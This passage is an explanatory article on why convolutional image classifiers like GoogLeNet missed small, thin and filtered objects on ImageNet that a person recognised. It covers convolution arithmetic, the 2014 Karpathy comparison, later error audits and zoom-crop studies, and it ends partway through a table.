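# Small, thin and filtered objects: where convolutional image classifiers fail and people do not

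## How a convolutional classifier reads a photograph

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and names what is in it, such as "strawberry" or "Siberian husky". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations using constants, called weights, that are learned from labelled examples. For years the usual design was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small grids of weights over the image to map where particular patterns occur. GoogLeNet, a CNN, won the field's main competition in 2014, but it made errors on very small or thin objects and on photographs altered with filters that a trained person did not make on the same images.

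### ImageNet and its yearly challenge

The photographs in that competition come from ImageNet, a collection of 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of it. By 2012 the subset had settled at 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. They gathered the pictures from Flickr and search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the object it was supposed to show. A hand check of 1,500 test images found only five labelling mistakes. The classes are much finer than those of everyday speech and include 120 breeds of dog.

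Each image has one label even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program that answers "apple" is not really wrong. So the organisers let every program return five labels and counted an error only when none of the five matched the image's label. The top-5 error is the share of images with such an error. Top-1 error is stricter because it considers only the label with the highest score.

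In classification, a program only has to name what is in the picture. In detection, it must also draw a box around every instance of every object on its list, and in segmentation it must mark the pixels that belong to each object. Because a classifier never has to show where an object is, it can identify a small one from its surroundings. For example, it can correctly answer "ping-pong ball" by using the table and the net. Russakovsky and colleagues added an intermediate task in 2011, which required one label and one box, to test whether programs had learned the object itself "rather than its image context".

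### From photograph to 224 pixels

GoogLeNet accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a larger photograph has to shrink first. A common recipe reduces the shorter side to 256 pixels and then cuts a 224-pixel square from the middle. In a photograph of a jetty 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high, the first step shrinks everything to a third of its original width and height. A ping-pong ball on the planks goes from 60 pixels across to 20, and a taut vertical rope behind it goes from 3 pixels wide to 1. The cut then discards about 43% of the shrunken picture, mostly at the left and right.

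For their contest entry, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) used a more elaborate procedure, described in *Going deeper with convolutions*, that averaged the network's output over 144 crops of each test image. They shrank the image to four sizes, with shorter sides of 256, 288, 320 and 352 pixels, and took three overlapping squares from each. They then took six views of each square (its four corners, its centre, and the whole square resized to 224 pixels) and a mirror image of each view. In training, the crops are random. The method they settled on after the contest used patches covering 8% to 100% of the image, so the same object appeared at many sizes.

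Every pixel in the crop is three numbers, for red, green and blue. The program subtracts the average over the training images, then passes the resulting 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers to the first layer.

### Convolution, with numbers

A kernel is a small grid of learned weights. The network places the kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). It then moves the kernel along and repeats the calculation. The sums, arranged by position, form a new grid called the feature map.

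The patch in this example is a greyscale piece of the jetty photograph, with the bright rope running down the middle of a dark background. Pixel values range from 0 for black to 255 for white, and the kernel is 3 by 3.

| Row | Pixels in the patch | Weights in the kernel | Products | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 200, 10 | −1, 2, −1 | −10, 400, −10 | 380 |
| Middle | 10, 200, 10 | −1, 2, −1 | −10, 400, −10 | 380 |
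| Bottom | 10, 200, 10 | −1, 2, −1 | −10, 400, −10 | 380 |

The total, 1,140, goes into the feature map. The same kernel gives 0 over plain background, where all nine pixels are 10. It gives −570 one pixel to the right of the rope, because the rope then lies under the kernel's left column. GoogLeNet replaces negative numbers with zero after every convolution, so the finished map holds 1,140 along the rope and zero on both sides. This kernel therefore detects thin, bright, vertical lines. In practice, training sets the weights, and they are rarely this tidy.

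For a colour image, a kernel has a separate grid of weights for red, green and blue, and adds the three results together. A layer has many kernels, each of which produces its own map. GoogLeNet's first layer has 64 kernels, each 7 by 7 pixels. Later layers apply kernels to the maps from earlier layers, so they can combine lines into corners, and corners into something like an ear.

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) lists two properties that distinguish a convolutional layer from an ordinary network layer. The first is local connectivity, which means each output depends only on a small patch of the input. The second is weight sharing, which means the layer uses the same weights at every position. If a rope in the photograph moves ten pixels to the left, its trace in the layer's output map also moves ten pixels to the left.

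### Why 224 pixels become 7 cells

The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. A stride of two makes the map half as wide and half as high as a stride of one does. Dumoulin and Visin note that this is equivalent to computing the stride-one map and keeping every other value along each axis. For an input of width *i*, a kernel of width *k*, a stride of *s* and a border of *p* zeros on each side, the output width is (*i* + 2*p* − *k*)/*s*, rounded down, plus one. GoogLeNet's first layer has *i* = 224, *k* = 7, *s* = 2 and *p* = 3, so its output width is 223/2, rounded down to 111, plus one, which is 112.

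Pooling shrinks a map without using any weights. Max pooling slides a window over the map and keeps the largest number inside the window at each step. If a 3 by 3 window holds one 1,140 and eight zeros, the output is 1,140 wherever that value sits in the window. The output therefore stays the same when a pattern shifts slightly within the window, but the pattern's exact position is lost.

GoogLeNet halves its maps five times in all.

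| Step in GoogLeNet | Size of each map | Number of maps | Total stride in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 224 × 224 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 × 7 convolution, stride 2 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 |
| First max pooling, stride 2 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 4 |
| Second max pooling, stride 2 | 28 × 28 | 192 | 8 |
| Third max pooling, stride 2 | 14 × 14 | 480 | 16 |
| Fourth max pooling, stride 2 | 7 × 7 | 832 | 32 |

The strides multiply, so one step in the last map corresponds to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 pixels in the crop, and 224 divided by 32 is 7. Layers between the halvings keep the map the same size and add more kernels. The final stage has 1,024 maps of 7 by 7 cells, which gives 1,024 numbers for each of 49 positions. That is 50,176 numbers in total, a third of what went in, so the network has discarded much less than the shrinking grid suggests.

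*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, the CNN family that later studies most often use as a baseline. The width and height of its feature maps also shrink from 112 to 56, 28, 14 and then 7. Pooling does only one of the halvings, and convolutions with a stride of two do the rest.

The region of the photograph that can affect each of the 49 cells is called the cell's receptive field, and these fields overlap heavily rather than forming separate 32-pixel tiles. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives the formula for their width. Each layer contributes its kernel width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers, and the width is the sum of these contributions plus one. For GoogLeNet as far as the 28 by 28 map, that is 6 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 27. Each cell there depends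 on a square 27 pixels wide, while neighbouring squares start only 8 pixels apart. By the end of a deep network, the fields are larger than the crop. The table in the accompanying code library, *receptive field*, gives 483 pixels for the 50-layer ResNet, with a total stride of 32, so every cell can in principle draw on the whole photograph.

In the last steps, GoogLeNet averages each of the 1,024 maps over its 49 cells, which leaves 1,024 numbers with no information about position. A final layer of weights turns these into 1,000 scores, one per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The network's five answers are the classes with the five largest numbers.

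### Small, thin and filtered

The usual measure of an object's size in a picture is the object-to-image ratio, the area of the object divided by the area of the image. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the average class in the contest's one-label-one-box task fills 35.8% of its image, equivalent to a block 134 pixels on a side in a 224-pixel square. ImageNet photographs are mostly framed around their subject. The contest's separate detection set has smaller objects, where sunglasses average 1.3% of the image and ping-pong balls 1.5%. At 1.3%, the block is about 26 pixels on a side, which is less than one step of the final map.

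A thin object is long but only a pixel or two wide, like the rope. A line two pixels wide across the full crop covers 0.9% of the area, but if it runs from corner to corner, a box around it covers the whole picture. ImageNet's annotators drew boxes, not outlines, so a ratio computed from their boxes can make a diagonal fishing rod seem very large.

The object in a filtered photograph may be big and central, but a person or phone app has changed the contrast, colours or sharpness of the whole image before the classifier receives it. These photo filters are separate from the network's kernels, which engineers often also call "filters" and whose weights come from training. The arithmetic can be identical, though. For example, replacing every pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood blurs the image, and this is a convolution with nine weights of one ninth. A photo filter changes the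 numbers that the kernels receive. If it halves the difference between rope and background, from 190 to 95, the line detector above gives 570 instead of 1,140.

### Transformers and visual tokens

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) replaced convolution altogether with a vision transformer, a design borrowed from language models. It cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels, flattens each into a list of 768 numbers, passes the list through one layer of weights, and adds a code for the patch's position. The patches then go through layers of self-attention, in which every patch takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with the weights depending on what the patches contain. The number of patches stays at 196 throughout, whereas a CNN's grid shrinks in stages. A CNN also has neighbourhoods built into every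 layer, while the transformer has to learn from data which patches are next to each other, and this takes many images. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the transformers scored a few points below ResNets of similar size. They caught up or pulled ahead after training on 14 million to 300 million.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. An image encoder, commonly a vision transformer, turns the picture into visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. One token usually covers more than one patch of the image. In the Qwen models, the encoder merges each 2 by 2 block of patches into one token, so patches 14 or 16 pixels wide become tokens 28 or 32 pixels wide (*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, 2026). InternVL cuts the image into at most 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and turns each tile into 256 tokens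 (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026).

These models accept pictures far larger than 224 pixels, up to a limit that differs by vendor. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) checked the rules against the token counts that the services reported. Recent Claude models shrink an image until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 tokens of 28 by 28 pixels. Gemini's default setting turns an image of any size into at most 1,120 tokens. The two OpenAI models tested keep the full size by default and reject a picture that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, such as a 7,680 by 4,320 photograph.

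*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) defines an object's size in tokens as *ms*/*t*, where *m* is the object's width in the original image, *s* is the factor by which the image shrinks and *t* is the width of a token. If the 60-pixel ping-pong ball is in a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph, Claude receives the photograph at 2,212 by 1,659 pixels, so the ball is about 33 pixels wide and spans 1.2 tokens. Under the 256-pixel recipe for a CNN, the same ball would be 5 pixels wide.

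## The 2014 comparison of a person with GoogLeNet

GoogLeNet, the winning entry, had a top-5 error of 6.7% on the full test set. To compare that with human performance, a person had to take the same test. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) describes how he ended up taking it himself. He worked at Stanford alongside the contest's organisers, and the results went into the paper he co-authored with Russakovsky and colleagues.

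A person can score below 100% on ImageNet even though people supplied the labels. The labellers only voted on whether a picture showed a particular class, such as a Border terrier, and choosing the right answer from 1,000 classes is much harder.

### Sitting the test

Karpathy built a web page that showed one test photograph next to the list of classes. Each class had 13 example pictures from the training set, and similar classes, such as motor vehicles, were grouped together. The user scrolled through the list or searched it by text, then clicked on five classes, the same number of guesses as the network had.

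He considered hiring Mechanical Turk workers and then paying undergraduates, before organising a labelling party for the experts in his lab. Even colleagues who had worked on the contest for some time found the task extremely hard. He made an easier version that used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 classes to about 100, but people still had error rates of 13% to 15%. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, untrained annotators most often make mistakes because they don't know the correct class is on the list.

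Karpathy trained himself on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 randomly chosen test images. He averaged about one image a minute, or roughly 25 hours for the test set, and reports that he enjoyed only about the first 200. He recognised some pictures quickly, but identifying a breed of dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes of concentrated effort.

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong | Total |
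|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy right | 1,352 | 72 | 1,424 |
| Karpathy wrong | 46 | 30 | 76 |
| Total | 1,398 | 102 | 1,500 |

Karpathy's error was therefore 5.1% and GoogLeNet's was 6.8%. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the two rates with a z-test, which gave a one-sided p-value of 0.022. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in Karpathy's favour would occur by chance about once in 45 tries. The z-test assumes that the two were scored on separate sets of photographs, but both were scored on the same set. A fairer test compares the 72 images that only GoogLeNet missed with the 46 that only Karpathy missed. If each was equally likely to be the one that failed, a split at least this far in Karpathy's favour would have a probability of about 0.01, so the result is a little stronger than the published p-value suggests.

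A second annotator trained on only 100 images and then labelled 258, with an error of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. Of this person's mistakes, 48.8% came from not spotting the right class in the list. Both annotators labelled 204 of the images, and only five were missed by both, two of which had faulty labels. If an image counts as correct when either person got it right, the human error on those 204 images is 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

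"Human-level accuracy" on ImageNet usually refers to the 5.1% error rate of one unusually patient person, Karpathy. By February 2015 several groups had reported lower error rates, and he added a note to his post saying that human accuracy "lives on a tradeoff curve" between effort and error. His labmates, who had little training, had error rates of up to 15%. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts could reach 3%, and that 2% was an optimistic lower limit.

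### What each of them got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues then sorted Karpathy's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 by hand, according to their apparent cause. They describe the counts as approximate.

| Apparent cause | GoogLeNet's errors | Karpathy's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Many objects and no clear subject | 24 | 12 |
| Very small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 0 |
| Abstract depiction, such as a sketch, statue or plush toy | 6 | 0 |
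| Very similar classes, such as breeds of dog | 7 | 28 |
| Unaware that the class was on the list | no count | 18 |
| Too few example pictures of the class | no count | 4 |
| Wrong label in the test set | about 5 | about 5 |

These rows omit about 25 of GoogLeNet's errors and nine of Karpathy's. The paper also has a miscellaneous group of images, without counts, on which people generally did better. It includes extreme close-ups, rotated pictures, largely hidden objects, collages, and objects that are easiest to identify by reading the text on them, such as a plain container marked "face powder".

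Karpathy made most of his errors because he didn't know something. He could see the dog clearly but didn't know the breed, or he didn't know that the right answer was available. Thirteen pictures also aren't always enough to learn a class. If all the examples of a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, have black coats, a person may wrongly rule out a brown one. GoogLeNet had trained on more than a million labelled pictures and made only seven errors between similar classes.

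Some of the network's 22 errors on small or thin objects were on pictures in which the object was the only one present. Russakovsky and colleagues give the examples of a standing person wearing sunglasses, a person holding a quill, and a small ant on the stem of a flower. The object GoogLeNet missed in the last example was the ant, since the contest's 1,000 classes include "ant" but not "stem". There is also no class for "person", so the person wearing sunglasses, though the largest thing in the photograph, was not a possible answer.

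Small or thin objects and filtered photographs together make up about a third of GoogLeNet's errors, enough to account for Karpathy's lead. If GoogLeNet had got the 22 small or thin objects right, its error would have been 5.3%, nearly level with his. If it had also got the 13 filtered photographs right, its error would have been about 4.5%, assuming no picture was in both groups.

Russakovsky and colleagues attributed the human advantage on small objects to context. For example, people can infer that a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand are probably a quill. They expected engineers to fix some of the network's weaknesses fairly easily, including its difficulty with filtered images and with reasoning over several scales. They thought abstract depictions might be harder.

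### How much weight the counts can bear

The difference between 22 errors and zero is too large to be due to chance in sampling the 1,500 photographs. GoogLeNet made such errors on 1.5% of the images, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.2%. Karpathy made none, which puts the corresponding upper limit for him at about 0.2%. He may still have got some of the 22 pictures wrong for another reason, because the paper reports only that none of his errors came from being unable to identify a small or thin object.

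The sorting of errors by cause is a bigger source of doubt. Russakovsky and colleagues do not say how small "very small" is, in pixels or as a share of the image, and they report no check by an independent judge. Karpathy took part in the analysis, so he helped judge the causes of his own errors. He could at least remember his reasoning, whereas the researchers had to infer the causes of GoogLeNet's errors from the photographs and the network's guesses. If the network misses a small ant in a dim, cluttered picture, the ant's size is only one possible cause.

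The figure for filters is even weaker, since it includes every filtered image that GoogLeNet misclassified, whether or not the filter caused the error. Karpathy also misclassified one filtered photograph, but the researchers judged that the filter had not caused the error. The paper does not mention a similar judgement for each of GoogLeNet's 13 errors on filtered images.

The 13% is the share of GoogLeNet's 102 errors that were on filtered photographs, not its error rate on such photographs. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many of the 1,398 pictures it classified correctly also had filters, and Russakovsky and colleagues did not publish a count. If 195 of the 1,500 photographs (13%) had filters, GoogLeNet would have missed 13 of those 195, or 6.7%. Its error rate on all 1,500 was 6.8%, so filters would have made almost no difference. If only 45 photographs had filters, it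 would have missed 29% of them, which would be a serious weakness.

Karpathy's errors can be used as a rough test of these possibilities. If 13% of all the photographs had filters and his errors were unrelated to them, about ten of his 76 errors should have been on filtered pictures, but only one was. This suggests that filters were less common in the sample than among GoogLeNet's errors, and so were associated with its failures. But a large share of Karpathy's errors were on animals in clear view, and people may filter those pictures less often than others. The evidence therefore suggests a real weakness but doesn't show how large it is. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote only that they "posit" that GoogLeNet is not very robust to filters.

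The 22 errors on small or thin objects also lack a denominator, because there is no count of the small objects that GoogLeNet got right. The comparison also covers only one network and, in effect, one person. The researchers suspected that other programs would make many of the same errors, but did not sort any other program's errors to find out.

### Size and texture across all the classes

Russakovsky and colleagues also looked for the effect of size without sorting any errors. For each class, they compared the best score of any contest entry between 2012 and 2014 with the average object-to-image ratio. This ratio ranged from 1.5% for swimming trunks to 85.6% for spider webs in the data for classification and for the one-label-one-box task. In a separate analysis, they compared classes whose objects have no visible texture, such as punching bags, with classes whose objects have a little,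 such as horses. They dropped some classes from this comparison so that the average object size was about the same in each group.

| Task | Correlation between size and score | Average score, no texture | Average score, low texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.14 | 90.5% | 94.6% |
| One label and one box | 0.40 | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| Detection | 0.41 | 33.2% | 42.9% |

The detection scores are mean average precision, which falls when a program misses objects or draws boxes around things that aren't there.

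Small objects could have been a major problem for classifiers even though the correlation between object size and accuracy across classes was only 0.14. If the relationship is a straight line, size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy between classes, but class averages can hide failures on small objects. A class that photographers usually shoot in close-up can contain a few pictures in which the object is tiny, and failures on those barely change the class's score. Classifiers can also name a small object from its surroundings, as with the ping-pong ball and the table. And 121 of the 1,000 classes had a best score of 100%, so the best scores among them can't vary with size.

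The correlations of about 0.4, however, probably make small objects look harder to recognise than they are, because a small object is harder to put a box around even after a program has recognised it. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated how often a program would pass this test if it copied a box from another picture of the same class. This chance score averaged 20.8% over all classes but was below 0.2% for ping-pong balls, and its correlation with object size was 0.9.

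Thin objects were a more consistent problem when a program had to locate them than when it only had to classify the image. In the one-label-one-box task, the hardest classes included "letter opener", "ladle", "pole" and "space bar", which had the lowest accuracy at 23.0%. In detection, they included "flute" and "nail". The hardest classes for classification alone were more mixed. They included "hook" and "water bottle" but also "velvet" and "restaurant", and the lowest accuracy was 59.0%.

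The 2014 errors depend on how much of the photograph an object takes up. An object that is small in real life isn't necessarily hard to detect. After a similar adjustment for size in the image, the contest's best detection scores averaged 44.5% for extra-small things such as strawberries and bow ties, compared with 39.0% for small things and 38.5% for medium-sized ones.

Texture made a difference of about four percentage points in classification accuracy, even when object size was held constant. The researchers found the same effect when they looked at natural and man-made classes separately, so it does not seem to be explained by man-made objects, which tend to have less texture, being harder in general (average accuracy was 92.8% for man-made objects and 97.0% for natural ones). A steel nail is thin and also has almost no texture, so we can't tell from a low score for "nail" which of the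 two is responsible. Later researchers studied networks' reliance on texture directly, using images made for the purpose.

### Later audits of ImageNet errors

As classifiers improved, other researchers also went through the remaining errors by hand. Three of these audits, from 2017 to 2022, cover much better networks than GoogLeNet, but none has a category for small or thin objects.

Lee, Agarwal and Kim (2017), in *Why Do Deep Neural Networks Still Not Recognize These Images?*, combined five CNNs, including three ResNets with 200 layers, and reached an error of 3.29%. They drew 400 of the failures at random, and an observer sorted them into five groups. In 79 cases the dataset's label was wrong, and in 61 the network's answer meant nearly the same as the label. In another 87, the picture contained both the labelled object, which did not stand out, and the object the network named. Some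 of those 87 labelled objects were presumably small, but Lee and colleagues did not measure their size, and they regarded these cases as a fault of the scoring. They attributed 43 more failures to pictures that are hard even for people, such as one of a bandage that looks like bacon.

The remaining 130 were plain mistakes by the network. According to Lee and colleagues, most of these photographs were unusual, with distorted lighting or motion blur. This gives some support to the 2014 finding about filters, since both concern changes to the whole image, but the team did not count how many correctly classified pictures had the same defects. They suggested training networks on pictures distorted in these ways.

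In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a much more thorough comparison, between five people and 72 models. The five prepared by practising on difficult animals and using a labelling guide of some 400 pages, and they could look at 100 example pictures per class, compared with Karpathy's 13. Each person then labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that other researchers collected by closely following the original procedure.

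Shankar and colleagues also changed the scoring. Each model or person gave one answer, which counted as correct if it matched anything in the picture. By this measure the best person scored 97.3% on the ImageNet images and the best model 95.5%. The gap was wider for inanimate objects, where three of the five people scored about 99% and the best model scored 95.0%. On ImageNetV2 the best model fell to 89.6% overall, while every person stayed within about one point of their own ImageNet score. Shankar and colleagues note that the five people beat the models of early 2015 by 3% to 9%, although the first claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet date from that time.

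All 72 models missed the same 27 images, of which 19 showed objects and eight showed living things. The paper prints four of them, with the correct labels "cup", "yawl", "nail" and "spotlight". It gives no count by size, so the nail is not enough to show that thin objects were still a special problem. The 19 objects are slightly more than the 16 or so expected if the models' shared failures had fallen evenly, since objects make up 590 of the 1,000 classes and the sample was balanced by class. The people's shared failures were far from even, as all five missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey.

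By 2022 models made so few errors that researchers could check every one. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a vision transformer with 3 billion weights in *When does dough become a bagel?*, using the roughly 20,000 validation images that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. About a fifth of these images had more than one acceptable label. The model seemed to make 676 mistakes. Five reviewers, who looked up taxis and animal species when necessary, decided that 298 were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was right or debatable or the original label was wrong.

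The panel sorted the other 378 mistakes into four groups. Confusions between similar classes made up 64.0%, and another 14.3% were pictures of something outside the 1,000 classes that resembled something inside them, such as a chinchilla that the model called a hamster. Unusual examples of a class accounted for 7.9%. The reviewers called the last 13.8% spurious correlations, in which the model named something that was not there, often because of the surroundings. In one case it answered "dishwasher" for a picture of cluttered dishes, and eight of the ten most similar training pictures also showed dishes with no dishwasher in view. A missed small object could end up in this group if the model named the scene instead, but Vasudevan and colleagues did not record object sizes. They judged about 41% of the 378 to be obvious mistakes to anyone who knew the classes.

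Errors on small objects in 2014 are hard to compare with those in the later audits because the scoring changed. The contest marked a program wrong if the label was "mouse" and its five answers all named larger things on the desk. The scoring of 2020 and 2022 accepts "desk", whether or not the program could have found the mouse. The newer rule is a fairer measure of whether an answer is true, but it removes some of the errors that small objects would have caused. It still counts errors on pictures that contain only the small object, which GoogLeNet also made in 2014.

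Even so, there can't have been many errors of that kind left on ImageNet by 2022. Vasudevan and colleagues also checked a second model, Greedy Soups, whose errors from all causes came to 1.4% of the images. GoogLeNet, with five guesses per image, had misclassified 1.5% because of small and thin objects alone. On the 1,000 ImageNet images that Shankar and colleagues' labellers had labelled, Greedy Soups scored 98.6% and the best person scored 97.4%. The person was still ahead on inanimate objects, by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one photograph.

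## The view that the input holds too little of the object

The simplest explanation for GoogLeNet's errors on small and thin objects is that resizing and cropping remove too much of the object before the image reaches the first layer. No choice of weights can restore what was removed. Suppose one photograph has an ant on a flower stem and another has a speck of dirt in the same place. If both shrink to the same 224-pixel crop, the network has to give both the same answer. On this view, more pixels on the object would reduce the errors, and a better network given the same crops would help little.

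### An ant and a quill in a large photograph

A photograph of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels might contain an ant 60 pixels long and a quill with a shaft 8 pixels wide. Shrinking the shorter side to 256 pixels multiplies every length by 256/1,500, or about 0.17. The last column gives the sizes when the shorter side is 352 pixels, the largest scale in GoogLeNet's contest entry.

| | Pixels in the photograph | Shorter side 256 | Shorter side 352 |
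|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the ant | 60 | 10.2 | 14.1 |
| Width of the quill's shaft | 8 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Thickness of an ant's leg | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

At 256 pixels, each new pixel replaces about 34 old ones. If the program averages those 34, a leg 2 pixels thick fills at most a third of any new pixel it crosses, and its contrast with the stem falls to a third or less. If the ant's body is 20 pixels wide, it shrinks from 1,200 pixels to about 35. Those 35 can show a dark, elongated blob, but most of the detail that distinguishes an ant from a seed is lost.

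The ant's final size depends only on its share of the photograph. In a 500 by 375 copy of the same picture, the ant is 15 pixels long, and it still ends up 10 pixels long after resizing. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) note in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that resizing standardises the apparent size of objects, whatever the resolution of the original. The resolution does matter for a comparison with people, because someone looking at the large original sees the ant at nearly six times the length the network gets, compared with one and a half times in the small copy.

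### The best of 324 crops

If missing pixels cause the errors, then cropping closer to the object should fix them. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ImageNet-Hard* on all of ImageNet's validation set and several other collections. They resized each photograph to 36 sizes, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. They divided each resized copy into a three-by-three grid and cut a 224-pixel square around the centre of each cell, padding with zeros where the picture was too small. This gave 324 versions of each photograph, some magnified and some shrunk. They counted a photograph as correct if a classifier labelled it correctly from at least one version.

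ResNet-50 went from 75.75% on the standard crop to 96.78% with all 324 versions, and the 36 most useful combinations of size and position were enough for 94.46%. AlexNet, the CNN that won the contest in 2012, went from 56.16% to 90.03%. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have improved since 2012 largely by learning where to zoom, with features not much better than AlexNet's.

These numbers are upper bounds, because the scoring uses an oracle, which is given the correct answer and picks a crop that produces it. A real classifier would have to choose among 324 versions that often produce different answers. The researchers also picked the 36 most useful settings separately for each classifier and collection, after checking which ones had worked.

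Extra tries also help by themselves. With 1,000 classes, 36 different random guesses include the right one 3.6% of the time, and 324 guesses include it 32.4% of the time. Blind luck therefore explains very little of the 94.46% result with 36 crops. But a network's wrong answers are not random. If ResNet-50 gives similar scores to two breeds of terrier, a slightly different crop can change its answer to the right one without showing the dog any better. In the results that Touvron and colleagues list, a standard ResNet-50 using a single crop is right 76.1% of the time with one answer and 92.9% of the time with five. Five answers from one ordinary crop are therefore right nearly as often as an oracle choosing among 36 crops. The 2014 contest already allowed five answers, so a large part of the gain may come from fixing errors that it would not have counted.

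The oracle's score also includes photographs classified correctly after zooming out. Zooming in helped more than zooming out on every collection, but some photographs may have been classified correctly only when the object was made smaller. Too little resolution can't have caused the original errors on those photographs, although the standard crop may have cut off something at the edge that was needed to classify them.

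Taesiri and colleagues also tested zoom without an oracle. They used MEMO, an existing method that makes 16 altered copies of a test photograph, adjusts the network to make its average answer over the copies more confident, and then classifies the original. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.13% to 77.50% when the copies were randomly zoomed crops, and to 77.27% with MEMO's usual alterations, such as rotations and colour changes. Zoomed crops therefore added about 1.4 percentage points, compared with nearly 19 for the oracle over 36 crops, and the usual alterations achieved most of that 1.4-point gain without zooming. This is only one method, and a better way of choosing crops might gain more.

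### Clutter goes with the crop

A close crop gives the object more pixels, but it also removes everything around it. In one example in *ImageNet-Hard*, a ResNet-50 attended to a kitchen appliance and misclassified a photograph of a pug, even though the dog was in the original crop. After the adjustment with zoomed crops, it attended to the dog and classified the photograph correctly.

The best evidence for zooming without an oracle has the same problem. ImageNet-A is a collection of real photographs chosen because classifiers got them wrong, and ResNet-50 scores under 1% on it. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every picture and kept the centre, the score rose to 14.58%. But they note that these photographs contain more distracting objects than ImageNet's do, and that zooming to the centre removes them.

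Two controls would separate the causes. The first cuts the object out of the already shrunken picture and enlarges it, which adds no detail. The second blanks out the surroundings and leaves the object at its old size. If either produced the same gain as a crop from the full-size original, the network already had enough pixels. Removing the surroundings can also hurt recognition. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the web, did not gain from zooming to the centre, even on ImageNet-A, and Taesiri and colleagues think it needs some background to recognise an object.

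Sketches, paintings and other renditions are harder to explain with this view. The table gives ResNet-50's results on two collections of them, with ImageNet for comparison.

| Collection | Standard crop | Best of 36 crops | 36 random guesses | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 75.75% | 94.46% | 3.6% | 77% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 35.39% | 61.42% | 18.0% | 40% |
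| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 22.91% | 41.71% | 3.6% | 24% |

Zooming added at least as many percentage points on the renditions in ImageNet-R as on the photographs, but it left far more errors. Most of those errors can't be due to too few pixels. CLIP scored 87.74% on ImageNet-R from one standard 224-pixel crop, well above what ResNet-50 scored with an oracle and 36 crops. The crops contained enough information to identify most of the objects, but ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, couldn't use it.

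ImageNet-Hard consists of 10,980 images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 versions used in the zoom study. ResNet-50 scores 14.74% on it, and the best model the team tested, EfficientNet-L2, scores 39.00% with inputs of 800 by 800 pixels. Models with larger inputs generally did better, but the extra pixels may not be the only reason, since EfficientNet-L2 had also learned from 300 million extra images. In a closer comparison between two versions of CLIP, increasing the input from 224 to 336 pixels raised the score only from 1.86% to 2.02%, though the test is biased against CLIP because it contains only images that CLIP had misclassified. The team also estimates that 14.7% of the labels are faulty.

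### Objects look smaller in testing than in training

Touvron and colleagues found a different problem in the same resizing step. Photographs are prepared differently for training and testing, so an object reaches the network at a different size in each.

In training, the program stretches a random rectangle of the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, so a small rectangle works like a zoom lens. In testing, it follows the 256-pixel recipe. For a square photograph, the ratio of the two apparent sizes is

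size in testing / size in training = *σ* × 256/224,

where *σ* is the width of the random rectangle as a fraction of the photograph's width. Since the area *σ*² varies evenly between 0.08 and 1, *σ* runs from 0.28 to 1. At the lower end the object looks about a third as large in testing as it did in training, and on average it looks about 0.80 times as large. In the photograph above, the ant would be anywhere from about 8 to 27 pixels long in training and 10 pixels long in the test. A CNN has no built-in way of treating a large ant and a small one alike, so it has to learn each size from examples.

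This predicts that a network trained on 224-pixel crops will do best on test crops 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as wide, or 280 pixels. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on a range of sizes without retraining it. The middle column shows how long the ant would be if the shorter side of the photograph grew in proportion to the crop.

| Width of the test crop | Length of the ant | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
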